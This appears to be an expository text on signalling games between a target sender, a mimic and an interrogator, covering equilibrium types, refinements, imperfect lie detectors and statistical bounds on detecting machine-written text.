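# Separating and pooling equilibria in signalling games between learning agents: when an interrogator can tell message sources apart

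## Senders, types and the interrogator

A signalling game models communication between a sender, who has a hidden characteristic called its type, and a receiver, who would like to know that type. The sender chooses a message. The receiver reads it, forms a belief about the sender's type and acts on that belief. Economists use such games to study hiring, and biologists use them to study courtship. They can also model a reader who has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

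The version of interest here has three players. An interrogator (the receiver) sends a question to two senders and gets back two anonymous answers. One answer comes from the target sender and the other from the mimic, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Leni, Levine and Quigley (2018), in *Seq2Seq Mimic Games*, set the rewards this way:

- The interrogator earns a reward for naming the source of a message correctly.
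- The target sender ("blue") earns a reward when the interrogator recognises its message as blue.
- The mimic ("red") earns a reward when the interrogator takes its message for blue.

After each round all the players see both messages, their true sources, the interrogator's guesses and the rewards.

The interrogator's interests therefore match the target sender's and directly oppose the mimic's. But each sender gains when the interrogator judges it to be the target sender, which causes most of the game's difficulty.

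### Where the game comes from

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game of this kind, which he called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who asks them questions and reads their typewritten answers. The man tries to make the interrogator misidentify them, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often. He left the theory of the game aside and assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would. Much of the missing theory came from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is. He argued that education can tell applicants apart only if it costs the more productive ones less. Zahavi (1975), in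 *Mate Selection*, made a related argument about animals. A peacock's long, bright tail attracts predators and slows escape, so only the best males can carry one, and a female that chooses by the tail is choosing a male that has passed a test. This idea became known as the handicap principle and has fared worse than Spence's. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject it outright, partly because later models showed that honest signalling does not require anybody to actually sacrifice much.

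### Beliefs, strategies and equilibrium

The formal definitions are short. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, state them for games with finitely many types, messages and actions. Chance draws the sender's type $\theta$ from a prior $\pi$, a probability distribution over types that all players know. The sender's strategy gives, for each type, a probability $q(m \mid \theta)$ of sending each message $m$. The receiver's strategy gives, for each message, a probability of taking each action. After reading $m$, the receiver replaces the prior with a posterior, which follows from Bayes' rule:

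$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, q(m \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(\theta')\, q(m \mid \theta')}$$

Suppose half of all senders are target senders and the rest are mimics. Target senders open with a greeting 80% of the time, and mimics do so 20% of the time. A greeting then raises the probability that the sender is a target sender from 0.5 to 0.8.

In the three-player game each answer has a prior of one half, since there is one sender of each type. The interrogator that Leni and colleagues built classifies each answer on its own, so the game is close to the textbook one with a single sender. (An interrogator that compared the two answers could do somewhat better, because it would use the fact that exactly one of them comes from the mimic.)

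A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player can gain by changing strategy, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies. The receiver's beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule after every message that some type sends. After an off-path message, which no type sends, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the definition allows any belief. An equilibrium can depend entirely on these off-path beliefs, as the pooling case below shows.

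### Separating, pooling and semi-separating equilibria

One small game can show all three kinds of equilibrium. Three in ten senders are target senders and the rest are mimics, and each sends either message *a* or message *b*. The interrogator reads the message and names the sender's type. It scores a point if it is right, so it names whichever type is more probable given the message. Either type of sender gains 1 if the interrogator names it a target sender. A mimic loses $c$ if it sends *a*, and there is no other penalty for sending a message.

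The first case is $c > 1$. If the target sender sends *a* and the mimic sends *b*, the posterior probability of the target sender is 1 after *a* and 0 after *b*, so the interrogator is always right. The mimic could pass for the target sender by switching to *a*, but it would lose more than the 1 it gained. This is a separating equilibrium, in which each type sends a message that the other does not. It is also strict, meaning that every player would lose by any deviation. Neither sender's payoff is reduced by $c$ in this equilibrium, because only the mimic loses $c$ by sending *a*, and it never does so. This fits Penn and Számadó's argument against the handicap principle, since honesty here depends on what the mimic would lose by sending a false message, and sending the true message need not reduce the sender's payoff.

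In a pooling equilibrium both types send the same message. If both send *b*, the posterior after *b* equals the prior, 0.3, so the interrogator always answers "mimic" and is right 70% of the time. Only the interrogator's belief about *a*, a message it never sees, keeps the target sender from switching to it. If the interrogator would put the probability of the target sender below one half after *a*, switching gains nothing. This equilibrium exists for every positive value of $c$, including values above 1, where a mimic could never profit from *a* and the belief looks unreasonable. Game theorists have proposed several refinements, extra conditions on off-path beliefs, to rule out such cases.

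Now let $c$ lie between 0 and 1. Full separation breaks down, because a mimic that sent *a* would gain more than it paid. There is, however, an equilibrium in which the target sender always sends *a* and the mimic sends *a* with probability 3/7. The posterior after *a* is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so the interrogator is indifferent between its two verdicts. If it answers "target sender" with probability $c$, the mimic is indifferent too, and nobody gains by changing. This is a semi-separating equilibrium: at least one type mixes, and the messages reveal the type only in part. It can never be strict, since a player that mixes has to be indifferent between the messages it mixes over.

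| Equilibrium | Target sender sends | Mimic sends | Posterior after *a* | Posterior after *b* | Interrogator is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separating ($c > 1$) | *a* | *b* | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Pooling (any $c > 0$) | *b* | *b* | open, at most 1/2 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Semi-separating ($0 < c < 1$) | *a* | *a* with probability 3/7, otherwise *b* | 1/2 | 0 | 70% |

The numbers 0.3, 3/7 and 1/2 come from a worked example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). The example is a different game, in which a prosecutor commits in advance to a rule for reporting evidence and a judge convicts at a posterior of one half. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) uses the same device in a model of costly reassurance between adversaries, where untrustworthy senders imitate trustworthy ones just often enough to leave the receiver's belief at the point where cooperation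 becomes worthwhile.

The last column of the table shows that the interrogator is right no more often in the semi-separating equilibrium than under pooling, even though it learns something from the messages, since *b* exposes the mimic for certain. The interrogator is always right after *b*, which is sent 40% of the time, and right half the time after *a*, which is sent the other 60%, so it is right 70% of the time overall. The mimic imitates just often enough that the information doesn't improve the interrogator's accuracy. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the messages reveal.

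A single game can also have many equilibria of the same kind. Spence's job-market game has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria, and some semi-separating equilibria, according to lecture notes from MIT.

### Two meanings of pooling

Writers on learning agents use "pooling" more loosely than textbooks do. Sahitaj and colleagues define a pooling equilibrium as one in which all types send the same message with certainty. Leni and colleagues use the word whenever the messages don't give the interrogator enough information to determine their sources.

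The two definitions can disagree. Suppose each type tosses a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b*. The posterior after either message equals the prior, so the interrogator learns nothing. Under the strict definition, this counts as semi-separating because the senders don't all send the same message, but that seems the wrong label for messages that carry no information. For agents that write strings of symbols with some randomness in every string, it is more useful to define pooling as both types drawing their messages from the same distribution. "Pooling" will have this wider sense from here on, with sending one identical message as a special case.

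The looser usage, though, combines two reasons an interrogator may fail. The two distributions may be identical, or they may differ in a way that this particular interrogator has not learned to detect. Only identical distributions make every interrogator fail, so a larger model or a longer training run might detect a difference that this one missed. Small differences are also easy to miss. With equal priors, if the target sender sends *a* 60% of the time and the mimic 50% of the time, the best possible interrogator is right 55% of the time on a single message, which could easily look like pooling in a short experiment.

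### Costly signals, cheap talk and messages that cannot be forged

Whether separation is possible depends heavily on what stops the mimic from copying the target sender's message. Nothing stops the mimic when messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify them. Turing noted that the woman in the imitation game can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" to her answers, but that this doesn't help her because the man can write the same.

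More generally, every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that this is the only kind of equilibrium when the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever its type. The mimic game meets that condition, since both senders want the verdict "target sender". If one message had a better chance of producing that verdict, both types would send it, and it would stop distinguishing them. Cheap talk can convey information when interests coincide. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and a receiver has to match it. Both score 0.5 on average without a channel, but can score 1 with two symbols. The target sender and the interrogator could coordinate in the same way if the mimic were not there to copy the target sender's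 messages.

A *costly signal* can restore separation if its cost differs by type. A cost that is the same for every sender does not help because, as Spence pointed out, everyone facing the same rewards then invests in the signal in the same way. Spence counted time and psychological strain as costs, along with money. For learning agents, Garrido-Merchán suggests that the cost could be scarce bandwidth, delay, or a turn that the agent could have used for something else.

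The mimic cannot send some messages at all. Spence distinguished signals, which an applicant can alter, from indices, such as age, which an applicant cannot. Biologists call a signal an index signal when a physical constraint makes it impossible to fake. In a game played with symbols, a length limit can have the same effect. If the target sender may write six symbols and the mimic only five, a six-symbol message must come from the target. In the small game above, it makes no difference whether sending *a* lowers the mimic's payoff by 2 or is impossible for the mimic.

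Turing's rules remove most evidence of this kind. Typewritten answers hide the voice, and the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. The remaining evidence favours the machine. Turing observed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man can hold its ability back. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and replies 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. An ability that only one type has can therefore expose a mimic that lacks it, but a mimic that has it can leave it unused.

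### Agents that learn

In the textbook game, players know the prior and the rewards, and work out their best strategies by reasoning. A learning agent starts with none of this. It has a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into probabilities over its next action. After each batch of rounds, a training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Leni and colleagues' agents are small neural networks that begin with no language and no knowledge of their own limits or anyone else's. A sender learns that it has a shorter length limit or a smaller network only through the rewards it gets. The interrogator trains a classifier on past messages labelled with their true sources and uses the classifier's output as its posterior, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

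This is close to Spence's own description of equilibrium as the resting point of a feedback loop. Employers hire on the basis of their beliefs, later find out how productive the new workers are, revise their beliefs and hire again. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the resulting data do not contradict. Spence added that the data can only test beliefs about signals employers actually observe, which is the off-path problem again. A trained interrogator has the same problem, because its response to a string that no sender has ever produced depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

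Garrido-Merchán concludes from the theory that an informative way of communicating that is not an equilibrium will not persist through training, whatever the design of the agents. This is probably right for agents that can find and learn any profitable deviation, but less certain for small ones. If a mimic's network cannot reproduce the target sender's messages, the interrogator may be able to identify the mimic indefinitely, even though copying the messages would increase its reward and no rule forbids it. When experimenters report that learning agents "reached a separating equilibrium", they usually mean that the interrogator could still tell the sources apart when training ended, and a more capable mimic might have prevented this.

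## Equilibrium theory: when types can be told apart

If we ignore limits on learning, whether the interrogator can identify a sender depends on the payoffs and on which messages each type can send. Equilibrium theory gives the exact conditions.

### Signals that cost one type more

Spence's job market gives the simplest payoff conditions. A high-type worker (the target sender) produces output worth 2, and a low-type worker (the mimic) produces output worth 1. Competition makes employers pay each worker's expected output. Suppose workers can get a certificate that has no effect on their output but costs the high type $c_H$ and the low type $c_L$.

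In a separating equilibrium only high types get the certificate, so employers pay $w_H = 2$ with it and $w_L = 1$ without it. The high type is willing to get it if $2 - c_H \geq 1$. The low type is willing to go without if $1 \geq 2 - c_L$. Together these give

$$c_H \leq w_H - w_L \leq c_L$$

The wage gap has to cover the high type's cost without covering the low type's. With costs of 0.5 and 1.5, the high type nets 1.5 with the certificate and 1 without it. The low type earns 1 and would net 0.5 by imitating.

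Spence's own example uses years of education rather than a certificate. A level $y$ costs the low type $y$ and the high type $y/2$, and employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold $y^*$. The condition becomes $1 < y^* < 2$. Every threshold in that range gives a separating equilibrium, but some are wasteful. Raising $y^*$ from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts workers no better but costs each high type another 0.4. Spence also showed that a cost difference isn't always enough. If education comes only in lumps of one or three units, three units cost the high type more than the wage gap, while one unit costs the low type no more than the gap and so doesn't keep that type out.

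A signal that identifies the target sender at low stakes can fail when passing for the target sender becomes more valuable. *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example in which the two abilities are 2 and 5.5, and education costs the low type 4 and the high type about 1.45. The wage gap of 3.5 lies between these costs, so the types separate. If the high ability rises to 12, the gap becomes 10, which exceeds the upper limit set by the low type's cost of 4. The low type would then buy education to imitate the high type, so separation is no longer possible. In one of the remaining equilibria, both types buy education and earn 7, because employers would take anyone without it for a low type.

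With more than two types, the usual requirement for separating them is the single-crossing condition: if a lower type is indifferent between two combinations of signal and response, a higher type must strictly prefer the one with the higher signal. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) builds a separating equilibrium from this condition and a few others, one of which makes very high signals unattractive even to the highest type. If that condition fails and the signal has a ceiling, the lowest types may separate while the higher ones pool at the ceiling.

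### Pooling and the intuitive criterion

The certificate game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gets a certificate. If the prior probability of the high type is 0.4, employers pay everyone $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. If they would treat a certificate as no evidence of type and still pay 1.4, a high type that got one would net only 0.9, so it doesn't get one. Even if employers believed with probability 0.9 that a certificate holder was a high type, the high type would gain nothing by getting one.

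In 1987 Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a restriction on such off-path beliefs. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets it out as a test in two steps:

1. Find the types that could possibly gain from the off-path message, assuming the most favourable response that any belief could justify.
2. Suppose the receiver believes that only those types send it. If one of them would then gain even from the least favourable response, the equilibrium fails.

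With a prior of 0.4, both types earn 1.4 in the pooling equilibrium. A certificate could raise the wage to at most 2, which would leave the high type with a net 1.5 and the low type with 0.5, so only the high type could gain from getting one. Employers should therefore attribute a certificate to a high type and pay 2. The high type should then get one, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

Pooling survives the criterion if the prior rises to 0.6. The pooling wage is then 1.6, and the high type can net at most 1.5 with a certificate. Neither type could gain from a certificate, so the criterion doesn't restrict beliefs about who would send it.

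| | Prior 0.4 | Prior 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage when nobody gets a certificate | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Most a high type could net with one | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most a low type could net with one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does pooling pass the intuitive criterion? | No | Yes |

Let $p$ be the prior on the high type. If the certificate is too expensive for the low type, the criterion removes pooling when $c_H < (1-p)(w_H - w_L)$, which here means $p < 1/2$. The separating equilibrium exists at either prior. At $p = 0.6$ there is also a semi-separating equilibrium, in which a third of high types get the certificate and employers pay 1.5 to everyone without a certificate.

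That pooling survives at 0.6 depends on the certificate being all or nothing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, goes through Cho and Kreps's result that with two types and a continuous signal, the criterion leaves only the cheapest separating equilibrium. To see why, keep the prior at 0.6 and use Spence's costs. A worker who departs from pooling by getting slightly more than 0.4 units of education can earn at most 2. That would leave a low type just under the 1.6 it already has, while a high type would net about 1.8. There is always a signal small enough for the high type and just too large for the low type, so no pooling equilibrium passes. (The argument breaks down with three or more types, where getting the same result takes a stricter refinement called D1.)

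This conclusion can be implausible. If only one worker in a hundred is a low type, pooling pays everyone 1.99, while the separating equilibrium with the least education pays low types 1 and leaves high types with 1.5. The criterion still selects separation, which makes everyone worse off. Zeng explains the problem using Joseph Stiglitz's objection that the criterion changes what employers believe about educated workers but holds fixed what they believe about the rest. If high types all get educated, the uneducated are all low types, and employers would stop paying them 1.99. Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria. In Spence's game it selects the equilibrium that is best for the high type, which is separation when low types are the majority and pooling when they are the minority. This seems more reasonable for a target sender that is already common, since it has little to gain from a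 costly signal that sets it apart.

With some noise, off-path beliefs are also no longer a matter of choice. In another of Rasmusen's variants, one worker in a thousand gets free education regardless of ability. Education is then no longer off the path, and if only these workers are educated, Bayes' rule implies that education reveals nothing about ability. Pooling almost survives, and the data now support the belief behind it. If instead only high types sent the signal by accident, Bayes' rule would favour separation. So among agents whose messages contain some randomness, the outcome may depend on which type produces the unusual messages. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) derives restrictions on play from a related idea, that patient senders experiment with signals that might benefit them.

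Refinements don't always favour separation either. In Cho and Kreps's best-known example, a stranger chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, then an onlooker decides whether to start a duel. The stranger is strong with probability 0.9, and the onlooker wants to fight only a weak one. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding the duel. The game has one equilibrium in which everybody eats quiche and another in which everybody drinks beer. The intuitive criterion removes the quiche equilibrium, because a weak stranger who already avoids the duel with their favourite breakfast has no reason to switch. In the beer equilibrium, which survives, the weak type always imitates the strong one. Wolitzky adds a version by Denti (2021) in which the onlooker pays to observe the breakfast. Full pooling on beer is then impossible, because the onlooker wouldn't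 pay to observe it and weak strangers would go back to quiche. But as the cost of observing falls to zero, the weak type's rate of imitation approaches 100%.

### When the mimic can copy everything

In the cases so far the types differ in costs or preferences. Now suppose that they don't, that the mimic can send every message the target sender can, and that the two types are equally common. Say that the interrogator *accepts* a message when it answers "target sender". Let $A_T$ be the overall probability that it accepts the target sender's message, and $A_M$ the same for the mimic's. The interrogator is right when it accepts the target sender or rejects the mimic, so its accuracy is

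$$\tfrac{1}{2} A_T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - A_M) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A_T - A_M)$$

The mimic can draw its messages from the same distribution as the target sender. Whatever rule the interrogator uses, the mimic is then accepted with probability $A_T$. In equilibrium the mimic must do at least as well as it would by copying, so $A_M \geq A_T$, and the interrogator's accuracy cannot exceed one half. The interrogator can always get one half by tossing a coin, so its equilibrium accuracy is exactly one half.

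This result holds in every equilibrium of the game, not just the ones where both types send the same message. Refinements cannot change it because the argument does not depend on off-path beliefs. It also implies that the two message distributions are identical. If they differed, the interrogator could beat one half by accepting exactly those messages that the target sender sends more often. Comparing the two senders' answers side by side would not help either, since two independent draws from the same distribution give no information about which sender produced which.

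When the types are not equally common, the same reasoning shows that the interrogator can be no more accurate than if it always named the more common type. The distributions can then differ a little, but not by enough to improve on that accuracy.

The argument assumes that the mimic knows the target sender's distribution and can reproduce it. If the interrogator asks questions, the mimic has to reproduce the distribution of replies to each one, so it would fail on a question about something only the target sender knows. The argument also assumes that copying doesn't reduce the mimic's payoff. If copying reduces it by at most $k$, in units where acceptance is worth 1, then $A_M \geq A_T - k$ and accuracy is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{k}{2}$.

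A small penalty for imitation may improve accuracy much less than that limit suggests. Take the earlier game in which a mimic loses $c$ by sending *a*, but make the types equally common. If some mimics avoided *a*, it would be more likely to come from the target sender than from a mimic, so the interrogator would always accept it. Every mimic would then want to send *a* if $c$ were below 1, the value of acceptance. So accuracy stays at one half for every $c$ below 1, and above 1 it can jump to 100%.

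### A message that only the target sender can send

A single message *d* that the target sender can send and the mimic cannot is enough for a fully separating equilibrium, however many other messages the two types share. The target sender always sends *d*, the mimic sends something else, and the interrogator accepts only *d*. No player can gain by deviating, because the mimic is rejected whatever it sends, the target sender is always accepted, and the interrogator is always right.

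Pooling can still be an equilibrium under the bare definition. If both types send some shared message, *d* is off the equilibrium path, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict beliefs after *d*. The interrogator may then believe that *d* came from the mimic, even though the mimic can't send it. If we require the interrogator to rule out any type that can't send the message, it must assign probability 1 to the target sender after *d*. The target sender can then guarantee acceptance by sending *d*, and it will do so if pooling leaves it any chance of rejection.

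Pooling usually leaves the target sender a chance to gain by switching to *d*. If target senders are in the minority, an interrogator that learns nothing rejects everyone, so the target sender switches and pooling ends. The same happens in the three-player game if the interrogator has to pick one of two answers, because under pooling it picks the wrong one half the time. The exception is an interrogator that judges one message at a time and already accepts everything, as it would if most senders were target senders. The target sender then has no reason to switch, and pooling can persist. This exception doesn't arise with employers who pay according to their beliefs, because even a small doubt lowers the wage.

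Economists call a broader version of this verifiable disclosure. Sobel defines a verifiable information game as one in which each type has a signal that only that type can send. The argument above needs such a signal only for the target sender. In the classic models by Grossman and Milgrom, a sender may disclose its information or stay silent, but it cannot lie. The result is called unravelling. Suppose sellers have goods worth 1, 2 or 3, in equal numbers, and buyers pay the expected value. If all sellers stay silent, the price is 2, so the sellers with goods worth 3 disclose. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 1.5, so those with goods worth 2 also disclose. Only sellers with goods worth 1 remain silent, so buyers can infer from silence that a good is worth 1.

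With a target sender and a mimic, unravelling takes a single step, because the target sender proves its type and the interrogator infers that a sender that doesn't is the mimic. This inference relies on the interrogator knowing that every target sender could have supplied the proof. If only half of them can send *d* and the types are equally common, a sender that doesn't send it is still a target sender with probability 1/3. The interrogator rejects such senders and is right 75% of the time, but it misjudges every target sender that couldn't send *d*.

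### Imitating some of the time

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied semi-separating play in a game between an established firm and its possible rivals. They were mainly interested in long series of encounters, but two periods are enough to show partial revelation.

The established firm is *committed* with probability 0.25 and *strategic* with probability 0.75. A committed firm always fights a rival with price cuts. A strategic firm chooses in the first period whether to fight its rival or share the market. The rival sees this choice, then leaves or stays. If the rival stays, a strategic firm shares the market in the second period. The strategic firm earns 3 in a period without a rival, 1 when it shares and 0 when it fights. The rival gets 1 from staying against a strategic firm, -1 from staying against a committed one and 0 from leaving. The strategic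 firm is the mimic because it wants the rival to think it is committed.

Separation is not an equilibrium. If strategic firms always shared, the rival would take a fight as proof of commitment and leave. A strategic firm could then earn $0 + 3 = 3$ by fighting, compared with $1 + 1 = 2$ by sharing. Pooling is not an equilibrium either. If strategic firms always fought, the rival would learn nothing from a fight and would stay, because it would expect to earn $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The strategic firm would then earn only 1, less than the 2 it could earn by sharing.

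In equilibrium the strategic firm fights with some probability $y$ that leaves the rival indifferent. That requires a posterior of one half after a fight:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75\,y} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{3}$$

The rival leaves half the time after a fight. Fighting then earns the strategic firm 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2, which is what it gets by sharing. Kreps and Wilson's general formula for the weaker firm's mixing also gives 1/3 for these payoffs with two encounters remaining.

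In half of all cases, a strategic firm reveals itself by sharing, yet the rival's expected payoff is still 0.5, so it gains nothing from this, like the interrogator in the earlier semi-separating example. The strategic firm doesn't gain from imitation either, since it earns 2, the same as an honest firm would. The committed firm benefits because its rival now leaves half the time.

Raising the strategic firm's payoff without a rival from 3 to 5 unexpectedly leaves its imitation rate at one in three. The rival adjusts instead, leaving after only a quarter of fights. The prior does change the imitation rate. If 90% of firms are strategic, they imitate one time in nine. If half or fewer are, they always imitate and the equilibrium becomes pooling.

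### Imperfect lie detectors

So far the receiver has seen only the sender's choice, but real deception often leaves other evidence. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) add a detector to a cheap-talk game in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. They apply the model to a network defender who disguises decoy computers, known as honeypots, as real systems while an attacker looks for signs of the disguise.

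The sender has type 0 or 1 and sends message 0 or 1. A message is honest if it matches the type. The detector raises an alarm with probability $\beta$ after a lie and with a lower probability $\alpha$ after an honest message. The receiver sees the message and whether there was an alarm, then guesses the type. The receiver wants to guess correctly, and both types of sender want it to guess wrong, whereas in the mimic games only the mimic does.

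The game has no separating equilibrium. If each type sent a different message, the receiver would infer the type from the message alone and dismiss any alarm as false. Either type could then fool the receiver by switching messages. This argument holds only if the detector is imperfect. With a perfect detector ($\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$), an alarm would prove a lie, and an honest separating equilibrium could exist. Pawlick and colleagues accordingly treat verifiable disclosure as the special case with a perfect detector and ordinary cheap talk as the case where alarms are random.

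Whether the types pool depends on the prior. The boundaries below follow from the model when $\beta = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the receiver.

| Prior probability of type 1 | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.125 | Pooling on either message |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Pooling on message 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Partial separation |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | Pooling on message 1 |
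| Above 0.875 | Pooling on either message |

When one type is very common, the receiver guesses that type regardless of the message or the alarm, so senders gain nothing by changing messages. In the middle range, the receiver would want to act on the alarm, which rules out pooling. If it believed every message without an alarm and disbelieved every message with one, an honest sender would fool it 30% of the time, through false alarms, and a liar only 10% of the time. Every sender would therefore choose honesty. But then every alarm would be false, the receiver would do better to ignore them, and senders would again gain by lying.

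The equilibrium therefore has mixing on both sides. With equally common types, each sender is honest three quarters of the time. An alarm is then equally likely to follow a lie or an honest message, and the receiver disbelieves the message after five alarms in six. It guesses the type correctly 75% of the time. (The paper's formula for the sender's strategy gives seven eighths instead of three quarters, but that would not leave the receiver indifferent after an alarm, as its mixing requires.)

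A high detection rate $\beta$ encourages honesty more than a low false-alarm rate $\alpha$ does. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, where the equilibrium is unique and the stakes are equal, senders are honest at least half the time if $\beta > 1 - \alpha$, and at most half the time if $\beta < 1 - \alpha$. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a lie goes undetected 30% of the time, while an honest message sets off the alarm only 10% of the time, so lying is the better way to fool a receiver that trusts the detector. Their numerical results suggest that, for a given difference $\beta - \alpha$, the receiver does best when the detector's two error rates are equal. In the earlier example, changing $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.8 and $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the receiver's accuracy from 75% to 80%.

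A detector is more useful when the target sender wants to be recognised. Suppose both senders in a mimic game claim to be the target sender, the types are equally common, and the claim sets off an alarm with probability $\beta = 0.9$ when it comes from the mimic and $\alpha = 0.3$ when it comes from the target sender. The interrogator can accept claims that don't set off the alarm and reject everything else. Neither sender gains by making a different claim, and the interrogator is right 80% of the time, even though the two messages are identical. The copying argument still limits the interrogator's accuracy, but the limit is now $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - \alpha)$, because the mimic can copy the claim but not the target sender's lower alarm rate.

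## Statistical theory: how long the messages must be

A mimic that copies the target sender imperfectly leaves some difference between their messages. How reliably the interrogator can detect this difference depends on how large it is and how much there is to read. To measure both, we hold the senders' strategies fixed for now. The target sender draws its messages from a distribution $P$ and the mimic from a distribution $Q$, and the interrogator must decide which distribution a message came from.

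### The smallest possible error

Suppose the types are equally common and the interrogator knows both distributions. Its best rule is to answer "target sender" after a message $x$ if $P(x) > Q(x)$, and "mimic" otherwise. It is then wrong only when the less likely source sent $x$, which happens with probability $\tfrac12\min\{P(x), Q(x)\}$. Summing over all messages gives the total error probability, which is half the overlap between the two distributions.

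Total variation distance (TV) measures how far the distributions fail to overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no message in common. Because $\min\{a,b\} = \tfrac12(a + b - |a-b|)$ and the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, the overlap equals $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. The smallest possible average error is therefore

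$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\right)$$

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) works through this derivation for essays that either a person or a machine may have written. Schnell argues that the overlap is a property of the evidence, so a better classifier can approach this limit but never beat it.

The example from here on is a pair of sources that write strings of zeros and ones. The target sender writes a one 60% of the time and the mimic 50% of the time. For a single symbol the TV is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, so the smallest error is 45%.

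When the types are not equally common, the interrogator weights each distribution by its prior. If $\pi$ is the prior on the target sender, the smallest error is $\sum_x \min\{\pi P(x), (1-\pi) Q(x)\}$, a formula that appears in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025). With $\pi = 0.3$, a single symbol from the example gives an error of 30%, which is what the interrogator would get by always answering "mimic". It would take at least five ones in a row to change its verdict. (Base rates matter for detectors of machine-written text for the same reason.)

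### One message or many

Such detectors usually give each text a score and leave the cut-off to the user. A common summary of how well the scores work is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove that every detector obeys

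$$\mathrm{AUROC} \leq \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At any cut-off, the share of machine texts that the detector flags exceeds the share of human texts that it flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates proves the formula. A TV of 0.1 limits the AUROC to 0.595, and an AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

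Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will get harder as language models improve. They acknowledge that this assumes better models bring the distribution of machine text closer to that of human text, and they support the assumption with two small experiments. In one, larger networks learned a synthetic language more accurately. In the other, the estimated TV between human text and the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell as the model got bigger. To make that estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five classes. This can hide differences but not create them, so the estimate is weak evidence about full texts. Developers may also train a model to write better than most people rather than like a typical person, in which case its distribution could stay well away from the human one.

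The best-known reply is Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accept the bound but point out that a detector can often read more than one text. Somebody who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The TV that matters is then the one between whole collections, and for independent samples it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

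$$\mathrm{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nC + o(n)}, \qquad C = -\ln \min_{0 \leq s \leq 1} \sum_x P(x)^s\, Q(x)^{1-s}$$

Here $C$ is a number called the Chernoff information, and $o(n)$ stands for a term that grows more slowly than $n$. For the example, $C$ is about 0.005, so in the long run every further 137 symbols or so halve the error. The limits for a few lengths are:

| Symbols read | TV | Best possible accuracy |
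| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 270 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 530 | 0.98 | 99% |

So the two results don't conflict, as Schnell also notes. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when the distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much more evidence is then needed to detect the remaining difference.

### How many samples are enough

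Chakraborty and colleagues put a number on this. If a single sample has a TV of $\delta$, then to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ they ask for

$$n = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right)$$

independent samples, where $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". Halving the difference between the sources therefore quadruples the number.

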